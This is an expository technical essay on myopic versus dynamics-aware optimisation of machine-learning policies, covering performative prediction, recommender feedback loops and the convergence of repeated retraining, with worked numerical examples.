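# Myopic and dynamics-aware optimisation of machine-learning policies

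## Policies, losses and environments that respond

Short-video feeds choose what to play next partly by predicting how long the viewer will watch each candidate. Because clips start automatically, clicks reveal little, and watch time has become the main sign of interest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Scalar*, note that platforms log watch time for nearly every clip they show and that predicted watch time directly affects ranking and exposure. People watch a clip with a high prediction partly because the platform places it near the top, and the platform then records that watch time. If the prediction is low, the clip may never play, leaving the platform with no record that could correct the estimate.

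Myopic optimisation means choosing a system's behaviour by its immediate score, as if such effects did not exist. Dynamics-aware optimisation counts them.

The size of these effects is hard to measure because platforms mostly show people what they would have liked anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of existing taste at Netflix, using a statistical model of what two million users chose from about 7,000 titles. They estimate that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. Exposure accounts for only 6.8% of the difference in viewing between the people who get a recommendation and an average user who does not. Existing taste explains 51.3%, and the remaining 41.9% comes from aiming recommendations at the people whom they sway most. The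 estimates assume that, given the recommender's information about a user and a title, the remaining variation in what it displays is as good as random. A randomised experiment gave the model some support, as its predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

What people watch then becomes part of the next model's training data. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system now in production at YouTube that learns to predict which videos users clicked in past logs. Earlier recommenders had helped choose the videos those users saw.

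### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule, usually learned from data, that maps what a system observes to what it does. In the feed, it maps a viewer's history and a set of candidate clips to the clip that plays next. At a bank, it might map an application to an interest rate. A prediction alone also counts as something a system does, because people or other programs may act on it.

The *loss* is the penalty for one outcome, for instance the number of seconds by which a watch-time prediction missed. The *risk* is the expected loss over a distribution of cases. For a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) and a distribution D, it is

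Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with the case z drawn from D.

Some fields count gains and speak of *reward*, which is loss with the sign reversed.

The *state* is everything about the environment now that affects what happens next. For a video platform that includes who still uses it, what they have grown used to, and which creators still bother to post. Once the state can change, somebody has to decide how much later losses matter. The *horizon* H is the number of future steps that count, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which each later step counts less:

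total loss = ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + … + γᴴℓ_H.

At γ = 0.9, a loss ten steps ahead weighs about 35% as much as the same loss now, and at γ = 0.5, about 0.1% as much. At γ = 0, only the current loss, ℓ₀, counts.

In industry the horizon is often very short. In *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues describe predicting immediate responses, such as clicks and watch time, as the dominant paradigm in commercial recommenders. Their system, which runs on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, adds a measure of how much a user watches of the same author's videos over seven days, with a decay factor across the days. They chose seven days because interest usually levels off by then and a longer window would slow training for little gain. Even with this window, the system must wait a week for a complete training label.

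### Three settings

In *supervised learning*, a model learns to predict an outcome y from features x, using examples where both are known. The usual assumption is that every case, past or future, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so the model's outputs cannot affect later cases. If this holds, the model with the lowest risk today also has the lowest risk tomorrow, so optimising for present performance also optimises for future performance.

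In hospitals, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that estimate whether a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge. A high estimate can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the forecast look wrong. The paper also discusses models that estimate the chance of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and if the patient then dies, the forecast looks right. The ordinary loss therefore goes up when the readmission forecast helps the patient and down when the mortality forecast contributes to a death, which is the opposite of what a hospital would want.

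In a *contextual bandit*, the system observes a context in each round (such as the viewer and the time of day), picks an action and receives a reward for that action. It does not find out what rewards the other actions would have brought, so it has to spend some rounds trying actions it knows little about. The next context comes from the same distribution whatever action the system picks. Showing a viewer a dull clip lowers the reward for that round but does not make the viewer less likely to return for the next.

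A *Markov decision process* drops that restriction. The environment is in some state s, the system takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). For example, a viewer who is shown a dull clip can leave the platform. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (their term for a change in the data that an algorithm itself causes), give an example about as small as one can make it. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other, except that here the other player is the agent's own past self. The state is simply its last move. The rewards are:

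| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives the agent ½ point more on the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by 1 point in either column. The agent therefore does best to cooperate for ever, at 0 points a step, if γ is greater than ½, and to defect for ever, at −½ a step, if γ is smaller.

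Choosing a *myopic policy* means seeking the lowest immediate loss and giving no weight to how the policy changes later cases, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Choosing a *dynamics-aware policy* means also considering its effect on future cases, and therefore on future losses. The two coincide in supervised learning with a fixed distribution. In a bandit problem they can differ only in how much to explore, since actions change only the information the system has. In a Markov decision process they can differ completely, but they don't always. With γ = 0.3, for example, an agent that includes future losses in its calculation still defects in the game above.

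### Objective, behaviour and test

People use "myopic" to describe a system's training objective, its resulting behaviour, and the test used to judge it. One of these can be myopic when another is not, and switching between the meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

Krueger and colleagues built their game to show that a myopic objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour. They trained agents on it with γ = 0, so the agents should have defected, and on their own the basic learners almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though the rewards and discount factor were unchanged. The outer loop had selected learners that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation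 when it compared them.

Cooperation can also persist without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, kept cooperating around 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, again with γ = 0. This happens because an agent that mostly repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for −½. This skewed sample can make its estimated rewards for cooperating and defecting about equal.

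A myopic objective can also be designed to produce far-sighted behaviour. *MONA* (2025) proposes a method that optimises only the immediate reward but includes in it an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects, so the foresight comes from the overseer.

The length of the test is another separate choice. If an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects start from the same state, the defector is half a point ahead after one step and the two are level after two. From the third step the cooperator leads, and its lead grows by half a point a step. A one-step test therefore ranks the defector first and a ten-step test ranks the cooperator first, whatever objective produced the policies. Krueger and colleagues found that the length of the test also mattered within training. When they used an outer loop that scored learners on their total reward over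 the last T steps, cooperation appeared only for T above one. A company that trains its feed on immediate watch time, but keeps whichever version has lost fewer users after a month, combines a myopic objective with a non-myopic test. As defined above, "myopic policy" refers to the objective.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In 1928 he argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because a forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave one form of this its usual name in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In 1954, Emile Grunberg and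 Franco Modigliani replied formally to Morgenstern in a study of prices, as did Herbert Simon in a study of election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Let ŷ be the published forecast, say a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(ŷ) be the share that results once voters have read it, both between 0 and 1. At ŷ = 0 the result cannot be below the forecast, and at ŷ = 1 it cannot be above it. If R is continuous, the forecast and the result must therefore be equal for some value of ŷ, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right. The argument shows only that an accurate forecast exists, and publishing an accurate forecast can still do harm. For example, a forecast of a bank run may be correct because it caused the run.

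Little of this reached statistics or machine learning, where the standard theory continued to assume that predictions do not affect the process they predict. The theory's central claim is that a model that does well on a large enough sample will do about as well on new cases, and the usual proofs need the new cases to come from the same distribution as the sample. This is reasonable for much of pattern recognition, since a handwritten digit does not change because a machine has read it. Where the data did shift after deployment, engineers retrained the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021; first released in 2020) named and formalised the neglected case, in which predictions change the data. "Performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I apologise" that do the thing they mention. The paper's opening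 example is a bank that judges an applicant risky, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. The paper replaces the fixed D with a *distribution map* D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, and scores each model by its *performative risk*, Risk(θ, D(θ)). Because θ appears twice, a model that retraining would leave unchanged need not be the one with the lowest performative risk.

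The formalism does not fit neatly into any of the three settings. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a special Markov decision process in which each action is the release of a whole model. In its basic form, the environment has no memory, so a model produces the same distribution whatever was deployed before it. That makes it closer to a bandit, except that whoever deploys the model sees the resulting data as well as the score. Perdomo and colleagues accept the lack of memory knowingly, because in the full generality of reinforcement learning (the study of learning in Markov decision processes) they would lose much of the structure that makes the problem tractable. The restriction is still serious for something like a video platform, where viewers who left because of last year's model do not all return when a new one replaces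 it. The framework needs a state to represent them, which later versions add.

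## What a myopic objective leaves out

The performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), contains θ twice. The first θ produces the predictions, and people respond to the second. Ordinary training adjusts only the first and treats the second as fixed. The omitted effect can be derived exactly from the gradient of the performative risk or, when the effects of past actions persist, from the value of each action.

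### Two terms in the gradient

Most models learn by *gradient descent*. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast the risk rises as each parameter increases, and each training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Let p_θ(z) be the probability of meeting case z (for continuous data, the probability density) once the model with parameters θ is in use. The performative risk is then

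PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(θ; z) p_θ(z) dz.

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two integrals:

∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(θ; z) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(θ; z) ∇p_θ(z) dz.

The first integral is already an average over D(θ). The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the second into one as well:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(θ; z)] + E[ℓ(θ; z) ∇log p_θ(z)], with z drawn from D(θ) in both terms.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient in this way. The term E[∇ℓ] is the average change in loss on the current cases. The other term covers changes in which cases turn up. It weights ∇log p_θ(z), the proportional rate at which case z becomes more common as a parameter increases, by the loss on that case. If raising a parameter makes high-loss cases more common and low-loss cases rarer, this term is positive, even when the loss on each case hardly changes. Because probabilities sum to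 one, the rates average out to zero, so the term is nonzero only if the cases that become more common differ in average loss from those that become rarer.

Ordinary training follows only E[∇ℓ], which it estimates by averaging ∇ℓ over the recorded cases. This requires only the records and the model. The other term depends on how the records would have differed under a slightly different model, and a batch of data collected under one model does not contain that information. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that even a company that collects new data before every gradient step is using only the ordinary term. Estimating the missing term requires comparing several models or assuming something about how people respond.

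Pricing illustrates the two terms. Suppose a shop sets a price θ, average demand is 100 − θ customers, and the loss is negative revenue. At a price of 40, the shop has 60 customers. If those customers stayed, raising the price by 1 would increase revenue by 60, so the ordinary term is −60. But the increase also drives away one customer who would have paid 40, so the missing term is +40. The sum is −20, so the shop should raise its price a little. At 50 the terms cancel, and revenue reaches its maximum of 2,500. A shop that followed only the ordinary term would keep raising the price until it reached 100, where average demand is zero. This example adapts one from Izzo and colleagues to pricing. In their version too, gradient steps that ignore the response can settle only at twice the best parameter value.

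A gradient describes tiny changes, but the same split works for a jump from the current model φ to a new model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They call lowering the first part *learning*, since it means doing better under current conditions, and lowering the part in brackets *steering*, since it means moving people to a distribution on which the loss is smaller. If the shop raises its price from 40 to 50 and sales stay at the 60 in its old records, revenue would be 50 × 60 = 3,000. Revenue is in fact 2,500, and the part in brackets accounts for the 500 difference. This version also holds where the gradient does not exist. The gradient formula requires probabilities to change smoothly with θ, and they may not if, for example, loan applicants do just enough to clear a bank's threshold.

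### Two parts of an action's value

So far, people have responded to a model all at once. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), Izzo, Ying and Zou argue that a population may need time to adapt, so that the data depend both on the current model and on the state the population was in before. With a state, the natural quantity to look at is the value of an action a taken in state s:

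Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected discounted total of rewards from s′ onwards under the policy in use. Setting γ = 0 removes everything after the plus sign.

In this example, a platform's audience has either High or Low trust in it, and at each step the platform publishes something sensational or something sober. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

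| Trust now | Content | Reward | Trust at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sensational | 10 | High or Low, 50% each |
| High | Sober | 8 | High |
| Low | Either | 2 | High 10%, Low 90% |

A myopic policy publishes sensational content in High, because 10 is more than 8. In Low it can do either, so suppose that it always publishes sensational content. Let H and L be the values of this policy starting from High and from Low. At γ = 0.9 they satisfy

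H = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5H + 0.5L)

L = 2 + 0.9 × (0.1H + 0.9L).

Collecting terms in the second equation gives 0.19L = 2 + 0.09H. Substituting this into the first gives H = 43.75 and L = 31.25. If the platform always publishes sober content, trust stays High, and the value starting from High is 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80. The myopic policy therefore gives up nearly half of what the platform could earn.

Even one sensational item is a mistake. Under the sober policy, the value of starting in Low is (2 + 0.09 × 80) / 0.19, or about 48.4. With this, one can compare a single sensational item in High, followed by sober content ever after, with sober content throughout:

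| Choice now, in High | Immediate reward | γ × expected future value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 10 | 57.8 | 67.8 |
| Sober | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The myopic objective includes only the first column of numbers, where sensational content leads by 2. Setting γ = 0 removes the column where sensational content trails by 14.2.

How patient must the platform be for this to matter? Let G be the gap in value between High and Low under the sober policy. A step in High earns 6 more than a step in Low, and an audience in Low stays there 90% of the time, so G = 6 + 0.9γG, or G = 6 / (1 − 0.9γ). A sensational item gains 2 now and loses the gap half the time, one step later. The two balance when

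2 = γ × 0.5 × 6 / (1 − 0.9γ),

which gives 2 − 1.8γ = 3γ, and so γ = 5/12, or about 0.42. Below this value sensational content is the better choice, and above it sober content is. At 5/12 the platform gives a reward three steps away only about 7% of the weight of one now, so sober content wins without much patience.

We can also compare what the policies earn per step in the long run, without discounting. If the platform always publishes sensational content, let h be the share of time in High. In the long run, trust falls as often as it recovers, so 0.5h = 0.1(1 − h), and h = 1/6. The average is then 10 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/6 = 3.33 per step, compared with 8 for sober content. With the sign reversed, these averages are what Kehrenberg and colleagues describe as the long-term performative risk, which is the expected loss on the distribution that eventually results if nobody replaces the model.

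Suppose the platform's only parameter is q, the share of sensational content it publishes in High. Trust is then High for 1/(1 + 5q) of the time, and the average reward is (8 + 12q)/(1 + 5q) per step. At q = 0, increasing q slightly raises the average at a rate of 2 if trust is held fixed. But it also reduces the share of time spent in High at a rate of 5, and each step lost from High reduces the reward by 6, which contributes −30. The full slope is therefore −28, whereas ordinary training follows only the +2 term and so increases q.

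### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose the platform runs an experiment in High, choosing sensational or sober content at random each time. Sensational items will average a reward of about 10 and sober ones about 8. These are correct estimates of R(s, a), and a larger sample will make them more precise and the platform more confident, correctly, that sensational content earns more immediate reward in High. The platform's mistake is to leave the next state out of the comparison, and more data on immediate reward won't correct that.

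Randomising in both states can make the result look even more convincing. If half the items are sensational, trust is High 2/7 of the time. Sensational items average 4.29 and sober ones 3.71, so sensational content wins a standard test. Sober content would have averaged 8 on its own, but it does badly here because the audience has lost trust after seeing the sensational items.

The records of a platform that already publishes only sensational content are no more helpful. Its audience is in Low for five steps out of six, where the choice of content makes no difference, and sensational content earns more in the remaining step. Retraining on these records gives the platform no reason to change, so the policy is performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers because the data collected there do not refute the model, even though a better one may exist.

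The platform could find the mistake by recording how trust changes after each item, or by testing each policy on its own audience. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the second test has to run long enough, because starting from High, the two policies are tied after two steps and sober content leads only from the third.

### The argument in four premises

The trust example is one instance of a general argument:

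1. The policy affects the state.
2. The state affects later loss.
3. The effect differs between the available policies.
4. Later loss matters to the evaluator, meaning whoever judges the policy.

If all four premises are true, the immediate loss leaves out something that the choice of policy affects and the evaluator cares about.

A myopic objective leaves nothing out if the policy does not affect the state. If sensational content had never reduced trust in the platform, it would have been worth 100 at γ = 0.9, against 80 for sober content, and the myopic choice would have been right. A firm with little influence over the people it serves is close to this case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss *performative power*, a measure of how much a firm can change people's data or behaviour by changing its algorithm. Under some regularity conditions, performative power limits how much more a firm could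 gain by steering people than by fitting its model to current conditions. They liken a firm with no performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price.

The state can also change without affecting later loss. An audience that distrusts the platform but has nowhere else to go might bring in as much money as before. If the rewards in Low were also 10 and 8, losing trust would not reduce the platform's later rewards. In the gradient, this corresponds to a shift in the distribution where the average loss is the same on the cases that become more common as on those that become rarer.

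A bad future counts against a policy only if another policy would lead to a better one. Suppose rival sites caused trust to fall half the time, whatever this platform published. The future part of the value would then be the same for both choices, so sensational content would be ahead by 2. In the original example, this already happens in Low, where both kinds of content give trust the same chance of recovering, so a myopic choice there does no damage.

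Whether later loss matters depends partly on what the evaluator wants. A platform that will close tomorrow has little reason to protect its audience's trust, and a manager who will leave within a year may behave as if γ were small. The other three premises are claims about how the world works, which an experiment could in principle settle.

Even if all four premises hold, the myopic policy can still be the right one. At γ = 0.3, the platform satisfies all four, yet sensational content is still the better choice. The myopic choice is a mistake only if it gives up more future value than it gains immediately, which depends on how likely the damage is and how long it lasts. If trust always recovered after one step in Low, the break-even discount factor would rise from 0.42 to 0.67. At γ = 0.9, with the original slow recovery, sensational content would be the better choice only if its chance of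 losing the audience's trust were below about 7%.

### Loss to the operator and loss to others

People who say that a myopic policy does harm may mean that it costs its operator money over time, as in the trust example, where every number is the platform's own earnings. They may also mean that it hurts people whose losses the objective doesn't include, such as readers misled by sensational stories.

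A longer horizon accounts only for later harm to the operator. The discounted total sums one kind of loss over time, and raising γ does not change what that loss measures. If sensational stories misled readers but the platform never lost their trust, it would earn 10 at every step, and no value of γ would make it stop showing such stories. Harm to readers counts only to the extent that it eventually costs the platform money. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about lending. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses profit and the borrower becomes poorer, but supervised learning typically leaves out the harm to the borrower.

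Taking people's response into account can even make things worse for some of them. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on a model's prediction, and *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) retells it as a loan problem. Two kinds of applicant repay with probability ½ + (μ + εθ) and ½ − (μ + εθ), where μ is how far the two kinds differ to begin with and ε is how strongly predictions push outcomes in the direction predicted. The bank's model predicts ½ + θ for the first kind and ½ − θ for the second, and its loss is the squared error.

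When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the myopic model, trained on the ordinary term alone, settles on predicted repayment rates of 76.7% for the stronger applicants and 23.3% for the weaker ones, which match the outcomes. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 90% and 10%, while the applicants actually repay 80% and 20% of the time. Its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more extreme and so easier to predict, which lowers the bank's average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170. They also cause the weaker applicants to default more often than under the myopic model.

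Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues mainly study an operator that shows people one model and uses another, much as an airline might advertise one fare on a comparison site and charge a different one on its own. The operator can then choose separately the two θs that are tied together in the performative risk. In the pricing example, a shop that advertises 50 and charges 60 takes in 3,000 instead of 2,500 if its 50 customers still pay. They also let the operator penalise itself for deceiving people, as it might if it feared for its reputation or expected users to leave. In their model, this self-imposed penalty was not enough to protect users, and they call for regulation that holds institutions accountable for deceptive deployment.

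## Retraining on data the model has shaped

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, the usual remedy is to collect recent data, fit a new model and deploy that instead. If the data changed because of the old model, the new one will change them again, and the company will soon have reason to retrain once more. Perdomo and colleagues study this cycle under the name *repeated risk minimisation*. In each round t, the company

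1. deploys the model with parameters θₜ,
2. collects data from the distribution that results, D(θₜ), and
3. finds the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)), which becomes θₜ₊₁.

Step 3 holds the distribution fixed, so the choice in each round is myopic, even though the company responds to every change in the data after it happens.

### Stable and optimal models

Retraining comes to rest when it returns the model that produced the data. Such a model is *performatively stable*:

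θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

Another model may do better than θ_O on the data that θ_O produces, but it would lose that advantage once deployed, because the data would change. This makes optimality much harder to check than stability. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a company can test a model for stability by retraining once on the model's own data, but to show that the model is optimal, the company would have to compare it with every other model, testing each on the data it would itself produce.

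The loan example in the previous section was a version of a coin-flip example that Perdomo and colleagues use to distinguish the two ideas. In their example, heads replaces repayment, a feature x of +1 or −1 replaces the two kinds of applicant, and c replaces ε. The model's predicted probability of heads is ½ + θx, the true probability is ½ + (μ + cθ)x, and the loss is again the squared error.

The best prediction on data produced by θₜ is the true probability, so retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = μ + cθₜ. With μ = 0.1 and c = 0.3, a company that starts from θ = 0 gets 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417 in its first four rounds of retraining. The sequence approaches the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − c) ≈ 0.143.

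To find the optimal model, split the expected squared error into the variance of the outcome and the squared gap between the true and predicted probabilities:

PR(θ) = ¼ − (μ + cθ)² + (μ + cθ − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2c)θ².

The slope is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2c), which is 0.25.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Predicted chance of heads when x = +1 | 64.3% | 75% |
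| True chance of heads when x = +1 | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Variance of the outcome | 0.2296 | 0.2194 |
| Squared gap between true and predicted | 0 | 0.0056 |
| Performative risk | 0.2296 | 0.2250 |

The stable model predicts the probabilities exactly but has a higher risk than the optimal model. As with the loans, the optimal model lowers risk by making outcomes more extreme, which reduces their variance. This reduction is larger than the risk added by its errors in the probabilities.

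Suppose the company starts with the optimal model, θ = 0.25, and then retrains as usual. On the data this model produces, the best fit is θ = 0.175, with a risk of 0.2194 compared with 0.225 for the model in use. When the company deploys the new model, the coin becomes less extreme and the model's risk rises to 0.2273. The next round replaces it with θ = 0.1525, whose risk once deployed is 0.2288. Each new model fits the existing data better than the model it replaces, but has a higher risk once deployed than its predecessor had. The risk eventually settles at 0.2296.

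### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and people do not respond too strongly. Their condition involves three numbers:

- The loss is *strongly convex* with constant m, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, with its gradient rising by at least m for each unit that θ moves.
- The loss is *smooth* with constant L, which means that its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ or in the case z.
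- The distribution map has *sensitivity* ε, which means that moving θ by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is less than m/L, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round of retraining reduces the distance to that model to at most εL/m times its previous value.

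The ratio εL/m bounds how much of a change in θ carries through one round of retraining. If θ moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the gradient of the risk at any given θ by at most εL. The gradient rises by at least m per unit of θ, so the point where it crosses zero, which is the next θ, moves by at most εL/m. If this ratio is less than one, the change shrinks with each round.

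For the coin, m and L are both 2 and ε equals c, so the ratio is 0.3. In the sequence above, each round multiplies the distance to 0.143 by exactly this ratio, so four rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance. With a ratio of 0.9, the same reduction could take 44 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues show that each assumption is needed by constructing a case where retraining fails without it. Without strong convexity, even a tiny response can prevent convergence. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best fit to the data is θ = −1. That makes y negative, and the best fit becomes θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between the two for ever, for any positive ε, however small.

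Retraining may have no stable model to converge to if the outcome changes abruptly with the prediction. Suppose a model predicts θ, the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is squared error. Predicting 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. That produces an outcome of 0, so retraining moves it back to 0. No model is stable, although θ = ½ is optimal. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common in practice. For example, schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a small change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome.

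The theorem guarantees stability and says nothing about optimality. A separate theorem in the 2020 paper limits how far apart the two can be. If K is the most that the loss itself can change when the case changes by one unit, then

distance between θ_S and θ_O ≤ 2Kε/m.

K is a different constant from L, which limits changes in the gradient. For the coin, with θ between 0 and ½ so that the predictions are probabilities, K is 1 and the bound is 0.3, while the actual distance is 0.107. When applicants adjust their records to suit a bank's model, the performatively optimal model is what game theory calls a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the best choice for a player who moves first and foresees the reply. The bound means that a bank that only retrains will end up close to this model if K and ε are small enough.

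### Stable models that are far from optimal

The bound is of little use when K is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can then be the worst one available. In their example, the loss is −Lθz + (m/2)θ², and every case has z = εθ.

For example, let θ be the effort a platform puts into a service, from 0 to 10, and let z be the public's interest in the service. If m and L are 1 and ε is 0.8, the platform earns θz − θ²/2, and interest settles at 0.8θ.

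At an effort of 10, interest is 8 and the platform earns 80 − 50 = 30. If interest stayed at 8, the best effort would be 8, for earnings of 32, so the platform cuts its effort to 8. Interest then falls to 6.4, and the platform earns 19.2. It retrains on the new data and cuts its effort to 6.4, which brings in 12.3. With further retraining, effort and earnings both fall towards zero.

Since ε = 0.8 is less than m/L = 1, the convergence theorem applies and retraining converges. The performative risk in this example is (m/2 − εL)θ². If ε is greater than m/(2L), the coefficient of θ² is negative and the stable model, θ = 0, has the highest risk. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model whenever ε is between m/(2L) and m/L. Allowing a wider range of effort can make the gap in risk between the best and worst models arbitrarily large. The distance bound still holds but is useless here,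 because with K = 10 it equals 16, which is more than the whole range of θ.

If ε is below m/(2L), the stable model in this example is also the optimal one. The threshold for retraining to settle down is twice as high, so a company that knows only that its retraining has settled down cannot tell whether ε is below m/(2L).

### Strong feedback and stable signals

These results describe models with a limited influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that on real platforms the influence is often large, and asks what retraining does then. He assumes that when a company deploys the model h, the average outcome for a case with features x is

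E[Y | x] = αf*(x) + βh(x).

The function f* is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. α is the strength of that signal, and β is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's example, Y is the time a visitor spends watching a video, f* might be the video's quality, and h is the predicted watch time, which affects Y through the video's placement. Subtracting ½ from everything in the coin example gives the same form, with x as the signal, α = μ and β = c.

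The company minimises the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. People usually add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it also shrinks the predictions and so weakens the feedback. Minimising separately for each x gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by β/(1 + δ). Unless the company happens to start at the fixed point, retraining converges if and only if |β| is less than 1 + δ, and its limit is

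αf*/(1 + δ − β).

The company can choose δ, so it can make retraining converge no matter how strong the positive feedback is. The mix of videos people see can also change from round to round without affecting the result, as long as no kind of video disappears.

In this example, α = 1 and β = 1.5, and quality and watch time are differences from the average, so both can be negative. The table gives each model as a multiple of f*, starting from a model that predicts zero for every video.

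| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (δ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | None |
| Penalty (δ = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 2 |

Without the penalty, retraining makes the predictions grow without limit unless it starts exactly at the stable model, αf*/(1 − β) = −2f*. That model ranks the best videos last, which lowers their watch time to f* − 3f* = −2f*, the value the model predicts.

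With the penalty, retraining converges to 2f*, which ranks the videos by quality. But the average watch time under this model is f* + 3f* = 4f*, twice what it predicts. The mean squared gap between prediction and average outcome is four times the mean of f*². A model that predicted zero for every video would have a quarter of that gap, and the upside-down model at −2f* would have none. If the noise and the mix of videos stay the same, the upside-down model therefore has the lowest squared error of any model, although viewers would presumably prefer the ranking at 2f*. We therefore can't infer accurate predictions from convergence, or a good ranking from accurate predictions.

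Hardt accepts that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. He gives the example of a click that is 90% due to the platform's ranking and 10% due to quality, and says that repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality. But the signal it recovers is f*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and this may include more than quality. A misleading thumbnail that attracts viewers wherever it appears is as much a part of f* as good editing.

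The ranking can also go wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. Hardt shows that each video's prediction then converges to its signal divided by 1 + δ − β(x), where β(x) is the video's feedback strength. Suppose one video has signal 1 and feedback strength 1.5, and a better one has signal 1.2 and feedback strength 0.5. With δ = 1, the predictions converge to 2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the worse video is ranked higher.

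If only the ranking matters, the company can instead rescale the model to a fixed size before each deployment. Hardt proves that the model's direction then converges to that of f* under any positive feedback of uniform strength, unless the model starts out pointing in exactly the opposite direction. Stronger feedback slows convergence. When the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, each round is guaranteed to remove only a tenth of the misalignment, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the model and f*. Hardt applies similar reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models generated.

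A company can therefore use three successive models to measure the feedback. In the table, the penalised models move by 0.5 and then by 0.375, a ratio of 0.75, and multiplying this by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. The method works after two rounds, whether or not retraining would converge, but it assumes that the signal and the feedback stayed the same throughout.

### Mixtures of models and the number of deployments

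Hardt's results rely on a particular form of response. If people can respond in any way, a stable model may not exist, as in the example with the jump at ½. Even when one exists, finding it can be *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem. Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the company pick at random from several models.

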